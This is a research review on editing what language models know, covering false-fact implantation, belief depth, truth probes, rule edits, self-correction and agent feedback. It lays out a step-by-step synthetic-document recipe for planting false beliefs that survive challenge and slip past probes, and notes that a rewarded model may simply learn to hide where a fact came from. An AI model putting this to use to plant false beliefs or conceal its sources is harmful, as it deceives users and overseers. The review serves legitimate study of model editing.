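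Standard tests often overstate how well an edit worked. Many use teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct beginning of the answer at each step and the model only has to predict the next piece. AlphaEdit scored 96.2 percent with teacher forcing and 78.0 percent without it, and even the unedited model scored 45.7 percent with it. Comparing the probabilities of the old and new answers can also mislead. The editor RLEdit typically made the new answer several thousand times as probable as the old one, yet the model did not keep that preference in the multiple-choice test.

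Both of these studies show the model the old answer, which might also disturb knowledge it learned in the ordinary way. Ten repetitions of "Toronto" might make a model say that a company based in London is in Toronto. A fair test would therefore compare an edited fact with an unedited one.

### Measuring the depth of a belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, build on this comparison. They define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from the model's original training, and they measure it in three ways:

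- Generality is the use of the fact in tasks that depend on it only indirectly. Suppose a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Does it write that temperature into the code for a smart oven, or allow for it when estimating what a bakery spends on maintenance?
- Robustness is how well the fact survives challenges and longer reasoning. The researchers told the model that its recent training contained a falsehood, asked it to find errors in a text stating the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.
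- Internal representation is how closely the network's vectors for the fact resemble its vectors for true statements.

The main experiments implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They ranged from plausible news events to claims that contradict basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For prompting, the researchers had Claude write 20 persuasive instructions and used the most effective one. For direct editing, they broke each story into single-sentence claims and applied AlphaEdit. They compared both with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents that treat the fact as true:

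1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, and then specific ideas for each type.
3. Have it write the documents, each about 500 tokens (pieces of words) long, then criticise and revise them.
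4. Put a short tag at the start of each document and mix 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.
5. Fine-tune the model with LoRA to predict the text of this mixture, apart from the tag.

Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact.

Prompting and training on synthetic documents both led the model to use the implanted fact in indirectly related tasks, but AlphaEdit mostly did not. Under pressure, the prompted model often abandoned the fact, while the model trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to convince its opponent.

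Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers let Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, and it switched between the false claim and the truth partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. The ROME edits that Gao and colleagues made to the same model rarely survived reasoning. The two studies used different facts and scoring, but the contrast suggests that a change to the weights can survive reasoning if the training is broad enough.

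Another comparison supports this explanation. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on 40,000 varied documents. But it was much worse at using the fact indirectly, so its learning was shallower than its answers to direct questions suggested.

Synthetic documents were least reliable for implanting claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text stating the law, it correctly called the law false. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim accounted for nearly 60 percent of the variation in most measures of how well the claim was implanted. A truth that conflicts with much of what a model has learned could therefore be as hard to implant as an implausible falsehood.

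### Looking inside the model

A model might learn to act as if a claim were true while still representing it as false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with truth probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors and label a statement true or false. They trained the probes on ordinary facts and then applied them to implanted ones. In models trained on synthetic documents, the probes usually labelled the implanted claim true and the original fact false, except for the most implausible claims. But the probes also labelled implanted claims true in the prompted model, which abandoned those claims under pressure, so passing this test is not enough to show that a model holds the new belief.

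For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, trained probes on these and on ordinary facts, and tested each probe on a fact it had not been trained on. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed all the invented events dated after the end of the model's training data and three of the five dated before it. A detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the false facts, though. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text did, and the probes may have relied on that.

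Learning a false fact can also disturb other beliefs. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) studied versions of Qwen3-8B that had each learned one false fact from synthetic documents. They measured how likely these models were to call things real or fictional, including Hogwarts and an invented river. The models had become worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, although their scores on three standard benchmarks had hardly changed.

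Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates a layer's internal vectors into the words they make more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared while a model processed text asserting a false claim. The signal was weak if the model had trained on that claim, but still clearly present for other false claims.

### Does a model have beliefs to revise?

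Hase and colleagues make the more basic objection that a model may not have one set of beliefs or any way of revising it, though research on editing usually assumes both. Models learn from text by many authors who disagree, so a model may be a simulator that predicts what different kinds of speakers would say. Any beliefs would then belong to the simulated speakers. An edit made with one bare sentence doesn't specify whose belief should change, which might explain why it works in some contexts and not others.

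A model may also resemble a database, which stores what people put into it whether or not the contents are consistent. Any contradictions would then be the developers' responsibility. But Hase and colleagues point out that developers also train chat models on human feedback, which rewards true and consistent answers to some extent. This training may push a model towards a single view of the world, but nobody knows how far.

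Even a model with a single view would need a way to revise that view. A model first learns to predict a fixed body of text, then learns from a fixed set of human judgements. Neither stage requires it to work out what else must change when one fact changes. An edit that makes "Canberra" more probable resembles further training in prediction, so there is little reason to expect it to make the model revise related beliefs.

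An experiment by Slocum and colleagues fits this view. They put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying the document was meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened belief in the most implausible facts but had little or no effect on the others. The models could recognise the documents as false when asked, but they still absorbed the contents in training. However, Hase and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative, which would be a rudimentary form of rational belief revision.

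### A test against an ideal reviser

Measuring how well a model revises its beliefs requires knowing what it should conclude, which is often unclear for real facts. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, for instance, both could be American or both could be Canadian. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by building an artificial world from 100,000 Wikidata facts, in which some properties make others more likely. For example, where people studied affects their probable occupations. They trained a small, 83-million-weight language model on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, to the same sentences.

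The Bayesian model starts by counting. If n(o) sentences give the answer o for a subject s and a relation r, such as a person and "educated at", then

p(o | s, r) = (1 + n(o)) / Σ (1 + n(o′))

where the sum runs over all possible answers o′. An edit enters as extra observations, either 1,000 of them or just enough to give the new answer a probability of at least 95 percent. To predict an occupation, the model considers every place where the person might have studied:

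p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school | person)

Changing the school therefore changes the predicted occupation automatically.

In one case, the researchers edited the model to say that Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University. In the study's artificial world, that edit should also change her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. Across the test cases, the edited model gave the new answer to the edited question essentially every time. But when the edit should also have changed a related answer, accuracy on that answer fell from 97 percent to 1 percent.

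The result comes from a very small model, and a larger one might do better. The 97 percent may also mean that the model memorised each person's occupation separately and never connected it with education. Even so, the model learned the edited fact almost perfectly but almost never revised what depended on it.

Training may supply some of the missing ability. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned a single model on documents about many false facts, with each fact stated in a special field of the prompt before its document. They then put new facts, which the model had not trained on, in that field. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B treated these facts as its own knowledge 9 percent of the time before training, 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. For most kinds of fact, it also used a new fact in indirect reasoning nearly as often as a model trained on that fact. But the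 new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the model gave them up more easily when a user objected.

### Is behaving like a believer enough?

A developer who corrects a fact wants the model to use it in relevant tasks, reason from it and keep it when a user wrongly objects. If the model does all this reliably, then for many practical purposes it may not matter whether it has beliefs in a fuller sense. Sutradhar and Roger accordingly say that a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does.

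This is a reasonable standard as long as the tests resemble real use and the developer has not trained the model to pass them. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding their model for using a fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. The model's scores improved on most tests, but the researchers warn that it may have learned only to stop mentioning the source.

Even a model that meets this standard has learned only one fact. Training on 40,000 documents about Canberra might lead it to plan diplomatic visits there and defend the answer against a sceptic, yet leave intact its habit of naming a country's most famous city as the capital. Belief depth measures how firmly a model holds a corrected fact and how widely it uses it, but doesn't include other questions where the same habit could produce a wrong answer.

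## Does correcting one error correct others of the same kind?

In the experiments so far, correcting a model on one problem has fixed only a small share of its other errors of the same kind. Accuracy on other problems with the same reasoning pattern usually rises by a few percentage points, and some of that rise may be unrelated to the pattern.

A correction that changed the underlying reasoning pattern could fix many errors at once. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) assembled five sets of arithmetic word problems for Qwen3-8B. The problems within a set have the same structure and differ only in names and numbers, and the model solved at most 4 percent of the problems in any set. The researchers were looking for failures, so the sets don't show how common such families of errors are.

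### Correcting one logic problem

Lei and colleagues ran the most direct test. They corrected a model on one logic problem at a time, then tested it on other problems built from the same template. The problems came from ContextHub, a collection that Hua, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *Disentangling Logic* (2024).

One ContextHub template gives the premises "if A or B, then C" and "C is false", and asks whether B is true. In a worded version, the premises are that land that has experienced uplift or strong erosion will have steep mountains, and that a certain area has none. The question is whether strong erosion shaped the area, and the correct answer is "False". An abstract version replaces the statements with random strings such as "vxkgr". Each template has 60 versions, with five abstract ones and five in each of 11 subject areas. The possible answers are "True", "False" and, if the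 premises don't settle the question, "N/A".

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and had it answer without writing out any reasoning. Each edit consisted of ten training steps on a single problem. The researchers measured generality and locality as follows. Let Sᵢ be the set of problems that share pattern i, and let θᵢₛ be the model's weights after an edit on problem s from that set. Let acc(θ, S) be the share of problems in S that a model with weights θ answers correctly. With N problems and m patterns in total,

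Generality = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₛ acc(θᵢₛ, Sᵢ without s)

Locality = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₛ (1/(m − 1)) Σⱼ acc(θᵢₛ, Sⱼ)

where s runs over the problems in Sᵢ and j over all patterns other than i. To calculate generality, one corrects the model on a problem, tests it on the other problems with the same pattern, starts again from the original model with the next problem, and averages the results. Locality uses the same edits but tests the model on other patterns.

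Neither formula subtracts the model's accuracy before the edit. An edit that changed nothing would still get a generality score equal to that accuracy, so generality scores mean little unless compared with it. The reported locality scores are much higher than the unedited model's accuracy, so they evidently count only problems the model got right before the edit.

The table shows generality for three ordinary editors, with locality in brackets. All figures are percentages.

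| Difficulty | Before editing | LoRA | ROME | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 60.7 | 63.8 (84.9) | 67.8 (89.8) | 67.9 (87.0) |
| Level 2 | 53.2 | 58.4 (91.5) | 61.3 (93.1) | 58.8 (93.3) |
| Level 3 | 45.1 | 50.1 (92.3) | 51.5 (94.6) | 54.2 (92.2) |

The gains range from 3.1 to 9.1 percentage points. The smallest, for LoRA at level 1, is about as large as the reported variation between runs. After the same edits, the model also lost about 15 percent of its correct answers on other patterns. REdit, the researchers' own method, reorganises the network's circuits before the edit. It corrects more errors of the same pattern than the other methods do, but still leaves many uncorrected.

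Raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, doesn't solve the problem. Lei and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 0.0002 and found that higher rates improved generality but reduced locality. A larger step moves the model further towards the right answer on other problems with the same pattern, but it also disturbs patterns that the model already handled well.

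In another small model, Gemma 3 1B, LoRA raised same-pattern accuracy at level 1 from 47.1 to 64.8 percent, a much larger gain than in Qwen. But the edited model kept only 76.3 percent of its correct answers on other patterns, so the edit changed much more than the pattern it was meant to correct.

### Did the model learn the rule or the answer?

Every version of a ContextHub template has the same right answer. In the mountain example, that answer is "False", whether the problem concerns erosion or random strings. An edit could therefore raise generality just by making the model output "False" more often, without changing how it handles "or" and "if".

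Locality would detect some of this shift toward "False", because the model would get more problems wrong when the right answer is "True" or "N/A". The losses in the table are consistent with such a shift. But locality is a weak test, especially at level 1, which has only six patterns (360 problems at 60 per template). Any other pattern whose answer is "False" would keep its correct answers under the same shift.

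ROME's results also raise doubts about whether the model learned a rule from the corrected problem. ROME succeeded on that problem much less often than the other editors, yet it raised accuracy on the remaining problems more than LoRA did at all three levels. A model that had learned a rule from the corrected problem would probably get that problem right first.

A better test uses patterns whose answers vary. Lei and colleagues also tested the methods on 600 school mathematics problems built from templates, such as one that asks how many items a person sold in April and May together. The right number changes from problem to problem, so a model can't improve by shifting towards one answer. All the methods did worse here than on logic, and ROME and AlphaEdit improved generality only a little. This supports the suspicion that such a shift raised the logic scores, although the mathematics problems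 are also harder.

On templates about dates, LoRA raised Qwen's same-pattern accuracy from 41.5 to 44.2 percent and AlphaEdit raised it to 50.8 percent. One template is set on Christmas Eve of a given year and asks for the next day's date from six options. The correct date depends on the year, so these gains are harder to attribute to the model favouring one answer, unless the correct option often has the same letter.

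None of these experiments fully separates the two explanations. A further experiment could compare other patterns that have the same answer as the corrected problem with patterns that have a different answer. If only the corrected pattern improved, the model would have learned something specific to that pattern.

### Changing a rule in one of its forms

A rule can take several forms, and a correction made in one form may not carry over to the others. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested this by extending a benchmark called RuleEdit from 80 to 200 rules from mathematics and introductory physics. Each edit replaces a true rule with a false one, in three forms. For example, the geometric mean of two numbers a and b is √(ab), and the edit changes it to √(a + b):

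- The formula is "G = √(a + b)".
- The description is "taking the square root of the sum of the numbers".
- The numerical instance gives the geometric mean of 16 and 9 as √(16 + 9) = 5. The true value is 12.

Wang and colleagues applied ROME and MEMIT to one form at a time and averaged the results. They checked whether the model gave the new answer to the edited prompt, whether it applied the new rule to numerical cases, and whether it followed the rule consistently across all three forms. The table gives the percentages.

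| Model | Editor | Edited prompt | Numerical cases | Consistent across forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | ROME | 80.2 | 20.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | MEMIT | 88.9 | 23.1 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 93.2 | 33.9 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 97.2 | 36.5 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | ROME | 95.3 | 38.9 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | MEMIT | 97.8 | 39.9 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 63.7 | 31.4 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 53.5 | 26.6 | 12.4 |

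On three of the four models, the edits usually succeeded on the prompts used to make them. But these models applied the new rule to numerical cases at most 40 percent of the time and followed it consistently across forms in about a fifth of cases or fewer. A model that repeats the new formula may still calculate with the old one. Putting the new rule in the prompt instead of the weights helped somewhat, but the consistency score did not exceed 29.1 percent.

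The numerical test can also be too easy. In the paper's worked example, the edit uses 16 and 9 and the test uses 12 and 13. Both pairs add up to 25, so a model that had only memorised "5" would pass. GPT-J did write out √(12 + 13) in this example, but a pair with a different sum would have been a better test.

Editing all three forms in the same layers raised Qwen2 7B's consistency across forms to 82.5 percent, from 19.6 percent with ordinary MEMIT. Much of this gain is direct teaching, because the edit contains every form that the test covers. Accuracy on numerical cases rose only from 39.9 to 50.6 percent. The researchers' own editor, DMLE, improved both scores further by changing different layers for different forms.

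RuleEdit implants false rules. True rules may be easier to teach, as true facts may be, but a true rule taught in one form would still have to carry over to others.

Form also matters when models learn true rules from many examples. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned several Qwen 1.5 models and GPT-3.5 on 1,280 abstract logic problems, about five for each ContextHub template. The models learned the abstract problems well but struggled with worded versions of the same templates, and larger models did only slightly better. Training on 1,280 worded problems instead improved performance on both kinds, even when all the training problems came from a single subject area. The exception was the hardest level, where results were poor overall. So even with several correct examples of each pattern, a model may learn the pattern only in the form it was shown, and the form chosen affects how well the model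 applies the pattern in other forms.

### Why so little carries over

Training on one question affects another to the extent that the two depend on the same weights. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others. In the version of their formula given in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a small training step on prompt x with answer y changes the log-probabilities of the next token after another prompt x′ by approximately

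Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, G describes how the training loss pushes the output for x, and A converts changes in the network's raw scores into changes in log-probability. K is the product of the gradients for the two prompts, and it is large when the same weights strongly affect both outputs. GradSim similarly compares gradients to predict how far an edit spreads to related facts.

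The formula doesn't account for logical relations between questions. Gradients may have little in common even when two questions call for the same rule, and may be similar for unrelated questions because they use the same words. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) tested this on Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned separate copies on single statements about invented things and measured how the probabilities of other statements changed.

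How much training on one statement affected another depended strongly on shared words and only weakly on shared meaning. After training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", with invented names in place of the letters, Phi-3 was equally likely to produce "A is bigger than C" and "C is bigger than A". It did much better when the same information was in the prompt, so it was able to make the inference, but training on the two statements wasn't enough to make it do so.

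### A small model of one correction and many

A simple calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how a correction can completely fix one case while barely affecting others. Real networks are more complicated.

Suppose a model's preference for a country's most famous city over its capital is a single score, computed as a weighted sum of the question's features. Every question has a shared feature of size 1, which represents the habit of choosing the famous city, and a private feature of size a, which represents everything specific to that country. Fully correcting an answer means moving its score by one unit.

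A developer corrects n countries. Let u be the change in the shared weight and v the change in each corrected country's private weight. By symmetry, v is the same for all of them. Every corrected country then has to satisfy

u + av = 1

Many combinations of u and v do this. Suppose training finds the one that changes the weights least, meaning that it minimises u² + nv². Gradient descent on squared error would reach this solution in a linear model that starts from its original weights. Substituting v = (1 − u)/a turns the quantity into

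u² + n(1 − u)²/a²

Setting its derivative to zero gives a²u = n(1 − u), and therefore

u = n/(n + a²)

An uncorrected country keeps its old private weight, so its score moves only by u. If a is 3, correcting Australia alone moves Turkey's score by 10 percent of the full correction. Nine corrections move it by 50 percent, and 81 move it by 90 percent.

With one correction, u is 0.1 and v is 0.3. The shared feature contributes 0.1 to Australia's correction, and the private feature contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Because the private feature is large, a small change to its weight has a large effect. But each additional country needs its own private change, while one change to the shared weight helps them all, so the smallest overall change relies more on the shared weight as corrections accumulate. Training on many varied cases can work for the same reason.

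The variety in the 81 corrections matters because, if they all used the same wording, they would also share a feature for that wording. Training could then tie the correction to that wording instead of the habit, and the model would improve less on questions worded differently. The models that Hua and colleagues trained on abstract problems may have learned something similar.

In this illustration, a reworded question about Australia has the same private feature as the original, so its score moves by the full unit, while the score for the question about Turkey moves by only a tenth of a unit.

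The calculation also suggests why a higher learning rate involves a trade-off. If training continues until Australia's score has moved by three units instead of one, Turkey's moves by 0.3 instead of 0.1. But the score of every other question with the shared feature also moves by 0.3, including those the model already answered correctly.

Scores can move without changing any answers. Suppose an answer flips only after its score has moved by half the full correction. With a equal to 3, the first eight corrections would flip none of the uncorrected answers, and the ninth would flip them all. In practice, the threshold would vary between answers, so the change would be more gradual, but a test that counts only right answers could still miss early progress.

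How well does the linear picture fit language models? *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* reports some support.

That 2025 paper found that K changes in size during fine-tuning but keeps almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. But *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly assumed that fine-tuning stays close to a linear approximation, and shows that a penalty for moving away from the original model can keep fine-tuning close to it. The linear approximation also implies that training on one statement should affect a second as much as training on the second affects the first. Matelsky and colleagues found that these influences were generally unequal in Phi-3, which is evidence against the approximation.

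### The transfer ratio

Generality scores mix what a model learned from a correction with what it already knew. The transfer ratio separates the two by comparing gains:

T = (gain on held-out same-pattern cases) / (gain on the corrected cases)

A held-out case is one that the developer did not use in the correction. T is 0 if the held-out cases do not change, 1 if they improve as much as the corrected cases, and negative if they get worse. In the linear illustration, the corrected cases gain one unit and the others gain u, so T = u = n/(n + a²). Qin and colleagues used a similar measure for logical consequences, dividing the gain in log-probability on a related fact by the gain on the edited fact.

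The two groups should start with similar error rates. Suppose that before the correction, the model got every corrected case wrong but 60 percent of the held-out cases right. If the correction fixed every error in both groups, accuracy would rise by 100 points on the corrected cases and 40 points on the held-out cases, so T would be only 0.4. The ratio also becomes unreliable when the correction mostly fails, because the gain in the denominator is then close to zero.

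The results of Lei and colleagues give a rough estimate of T. Their generality formula averages over all problems in a pattern, including those the model already got right. If every LoRA edit succeeded, accuracy on the edited problems at level 1 rose from 60.7 to 100 percent, a gain of 39.3 points. Accuracy on the other problems rose by 3.1 points, so T is about 0.08. The same calculation gives 0.11 at level 2 and 0.09 at level 3. For AlphaEdit, the three values are 0.18, 0.12 and 0.17.

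These values are close to the 0.1 in the illustration only because of the value that happened to be chosen for a. They would be somewhat higher if some edits failed, and they include any gain from the model giving one answer more often overall. They also vary between models. For Gemma at level 1, T is 0.33 with LoRA and 0.42 with AlphaEdit, though with either editor the model lost almost a quarter of its correct answers on other patterns.

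### Cases the pattern already got right

A high transfer ratio can also do harm. The famous-city habit gives the right answer for France, and questions about France and Turkey share the same feature. In the illustration, 81 corrections therefore also move the score for Paris away from the right answer, by 90 percent of a full correction. The model may still say "Paris" because it has stored that fact separately. The corrections would be more likely to cause an error for a less familiar country whose largest city is its capital.

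One remedy is to also train the model to keep its answers in cases where the habit is right. Suppose the developer adds 81 such countries, each with a target change of zero. The smallest weight change that satisfies all 162 requirements moves an uncorrected country by only 47 percent of a full correction, whether the habit is right or wrong there. This helps protect the correct answer for France, Paris, but it also weakens the correction for Turkey, because the shared feature is the same for both countries.

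Now suppose there is also a feature of size 1 that appears only where the habit fails. For capitals, it could be a stored association of the country with some other city as its seat of government. Training can use this feature to treat the two groups differently. The table shows how far the scores of new countries move in each case, again with *a* = 3.

| Training | Country where the habit fails | Country where the habit is right |
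|---|---|---|
| 81 corrections | 90% | 90% |
| 81 corrections and 81 right answers to keep | 47% | 47% |
| The same, with a feature that marks the failures | 91% | 8% |

In the last row, the model has in effect learned to name the most famous city unless something indicates that the government sits elsewhere, which preserves the habit where it works. Learning this exception requires examples where the habit fails and some feature in the network that distinguishes those cases from the rest. If the model has no information about where a country's government sits, training on other countries cannot teach it whether that country is an exception.

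Training a model only on corrected errors can make it much less accurate. In *RESCUE*, Liu and colleagues used LoRA to train two models on mixed collections of corrected mathematics errors, then tested them on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B improved from 80 to 88 percent, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 73 to 50 percent. The experiment doesn't show whether Llama's score fell because it lost reasoning patterns that had worked before or because of some other effect of the training.

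Inferring "no aneurysm" from "no bleeding" is also valid only if the cause always produces the expected sign. The inference fails when the cause may produce a different sign instead, such as swelling. A model trained only on cases where the inference fails might learn to reject valid inferences too. It needs examples of both kinds to learn that the right answer depends on whether another sign is still possible.

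## Does telling a model about its mistake change how it reasons later?

A correction made in conversation changes the prompt but not the model's weights, so any reasoning pattern behind the mistake remains in the weights. In experiments, such corrections sometimes help a model recover and sometimes make it repeat the error. Software can also save a lesson from the mistake and add it to the prompt in later tasks. This has improved results on new problems, but wrong or overly general lessons have caused new errors.

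### Reviewing an answer without help

A model that checks its own answer uses the same weights that produced it. If it named Sydney because of a bias toward famous cities, the same bias can lead it to approve that answer on review.

Early results were poor. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then revise it. The models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside information about what was wrong, and often did worse after the review, according to Silver, Sun and colleagues' summary in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025).

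Training has since changed this. SCoRe (2024) taught models to correct themselves through reinforcement learning, which makes higher-reward outputs more likely. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 learned to check their work as they write, largely through rewards for correct final answers.

Silver and colleagues measured the difference by inserting errors into models' solutions. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem, another model added an error, and the original model then continued as if it had written the whole opening itself. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime. The error changed this to 1.5. When Llama 3.3 70B continued the solution, it wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and used that instead.

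The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems that four of the models solved.

| Model | No planted error | Error in the model's own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

R1, a reasoning model, recovered from almost all the errors. QwQ, also a reasoning model, recovered far less often when another model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ tended to check its work only when the text before it was in its usual style.

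When a model fails to correct itself, does it lack the necessary knowledge? Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own answer. In one example, a model that read "The answer is 3" in a user's question about 1 + 1 replied that the answer was 2. When the same sentence was in its own answer, it ended its turn without a correction. Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot:

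Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reached the right answer 80 percent of the time when the error came from the user, but 20 percent of the time when the error was in its own answer, its blind spot would be 75 percent.

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. These models often had the knowledge to correct an error but didn't use it on their own text. The reasoning models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, had little or no blind spot.

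Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7 percent of the errors in its own answers with its reasoning mode off. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8 percent, slightly more than the 84.3 percent the model reached with reasoning mode on.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In the usual collections of example conversations, the typical answer contains no words that might introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. The model corrected more errors in mathematics problems even though more than 98 percent of the examples came from other subjects, so a general habit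 of checking can carry over from one subject to another.

There seem to be at least two ways to trigger this checking. Tsui found that a model's internal vectors differ consistently depending on whether an error is in its own answer or in the user's message. Shifting the vectors in one layer towards the user-message state led two small models to correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the vectors in this direction, so it probably works through a different mechanism.

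However, all these results come from errors that a researcher or another program inserted. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. They must have missed some of the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge. They may have missed others because of a faulty reasoning pattern, which could lead a model to make an error and then accept it on review. The word "Wait" prompts a model to check its work, but the model can still use the same faulty pattern when it checks. A planted error doesn't come from such a pattern, and a model can often find it by rereading the problem.

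### Feedback that makes an error more likely

Outside feedback at least gives a model evidence that something is wrong. But Gumaan (2026) found in *Feedback That Backfires* that the usual way of supplying it can make things worse. The study looked at agents, which are models that use software tools such as a calendar or a contact list. When a call to a tool fails, the software around the model usually adds the call and the error message to the prompt, then has the model continue.

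Gumaan compared the probability of the failed call before and after this addition:

G = log P(failed call | prompt before the attempt) − log P(failed call | prompt with the failure added)

G is positive if recording the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call. It was negative for all six models tested, averaging −17.4 on the tool tasks. That is about −1.03 per token, so each token of the failed call became roughly 2.8 times as probable on average. In a choice between the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

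The added text could have this effect because it contains the failed call, which the model may copy, or because of what the error message says. To separate these, Gumaan also tested a neutral message that acknowledged the call without reporting success or failure. The total effect then splits into two parts:

−G = (change from adding the call with a neutral message) + (change from replacing the neutral message with the error)

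Copying accounted for 83 percent of the effect. The error message also made the failed call slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty detail again. In a second set of tests, on repairing short Python programs, the error message usually made the faulty program slightly less likely, so these models could make some use of it, but copying had a far stronger effect in the opposite direction. Edited models behave similarly when an edit that says "is not English" makes "English" more likely.

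The correct call also became more probable, since it shares most of its wording with the failed one. But its log-probability rose by only 4.3 on average, much less than the failed call's.

Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76 percent of the effect. Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls left the effect about the same. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it restored the prompt that had led to the failure. Software can also block the model from writing the exact call again.

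These results may not apply to current large models. The six models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights, and within each model family the larger ones showed a weaker effect. Almost all the word-for-word repeats came from one family, SmolLM2. Gumaan created the failing calls by altering correct ones, so most were mistakes the models had been unlikely to make. A call a model chose itself would start with a higher probability, and feedback might affect it differently.

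### Feedback on the kind of mistake

Feedback can also identify where a solution went wrong and why. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, trained four small models on physics problems with feedback of this sort. The process has four steps:

1. The model writes a solution in numbered steps.
2. GPT-4o compares the solution with the correct one and finds the first wrong step. It classifies the error as a misreading of the problem, a wrong physical principle or a miscalculation.
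3. The model receives feedback suited to that kind of error. For a misreading, it is told to reread the problem. For a wrong principle, the feedback includes relevant formulas from a reference collection, and for a miscalculation it includes the result of a correct computation.
4. The model revises its solution, and training rewards the revision according to how far it gets before the first error.

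If the first error is in step e of a solution with n steps, the reward is

r = e / (n + 1)

A five-step solution scores 4/6 if its first error is in step 4 and 1/6 if its first error is in step 1. A fully correct solution scores 1.

After training, the models answered new problems without feedback. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 64.4 percent across five benchmarks. It averaged 44.8 percent without this training, 51.2 percent with formulas added to the prompt, and 44.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions. The comparison methods gave the model no feedback on its own errors, so we can't tell from their lower scores how much of the improvement came from identifying the right kind of mistake.

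Errors of principle, such as applying a physical law where it doesn't hold, were the hardest to remove. At best, they fell from 89.7 to 68.7 percent of the wrong answers, while miscalculations fell from 56.9 to 23.5 percent. Feedback on individual solutions left much of this faulty reasoning pattern in place, even when the feedback was part of training.

### Saving a lesson for later tasks

Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, compared four ways for an agent to recover from a failed task:

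- Retrying means running the same model again with nothing saved.
- With reflection in context, the model writes down what went wrong and has this text in its prompt when it tries again.
- A skills file collects lessons from many tasks in one document, which the software adds to the prompt.
- With an adapter, the model turns its reflection into up to 24 short training examples, and the software uses them to train a small set of LoRA matrices, which it can load or remove as needed.

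The researchers call their adapter method Self-Direction. Building one adapter took about eight minutes on a single high-end processor. The model was told only that its answer was wrong, or that it had crashed or run out of steps. It was not given the right answer, so it had to work out the lesson from its own failed attempt.

The main comparison used Qwen3.6-27B on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, calculations and work with files. The model solved 38.8 percent at the first attempt. Allowing three attempts raised this by 10.9 percentage points, and Self-Direction raised it by 17.0 points. Putting the reflections in the prompt raised it by 6.7 points, less than allowing three attempts did.

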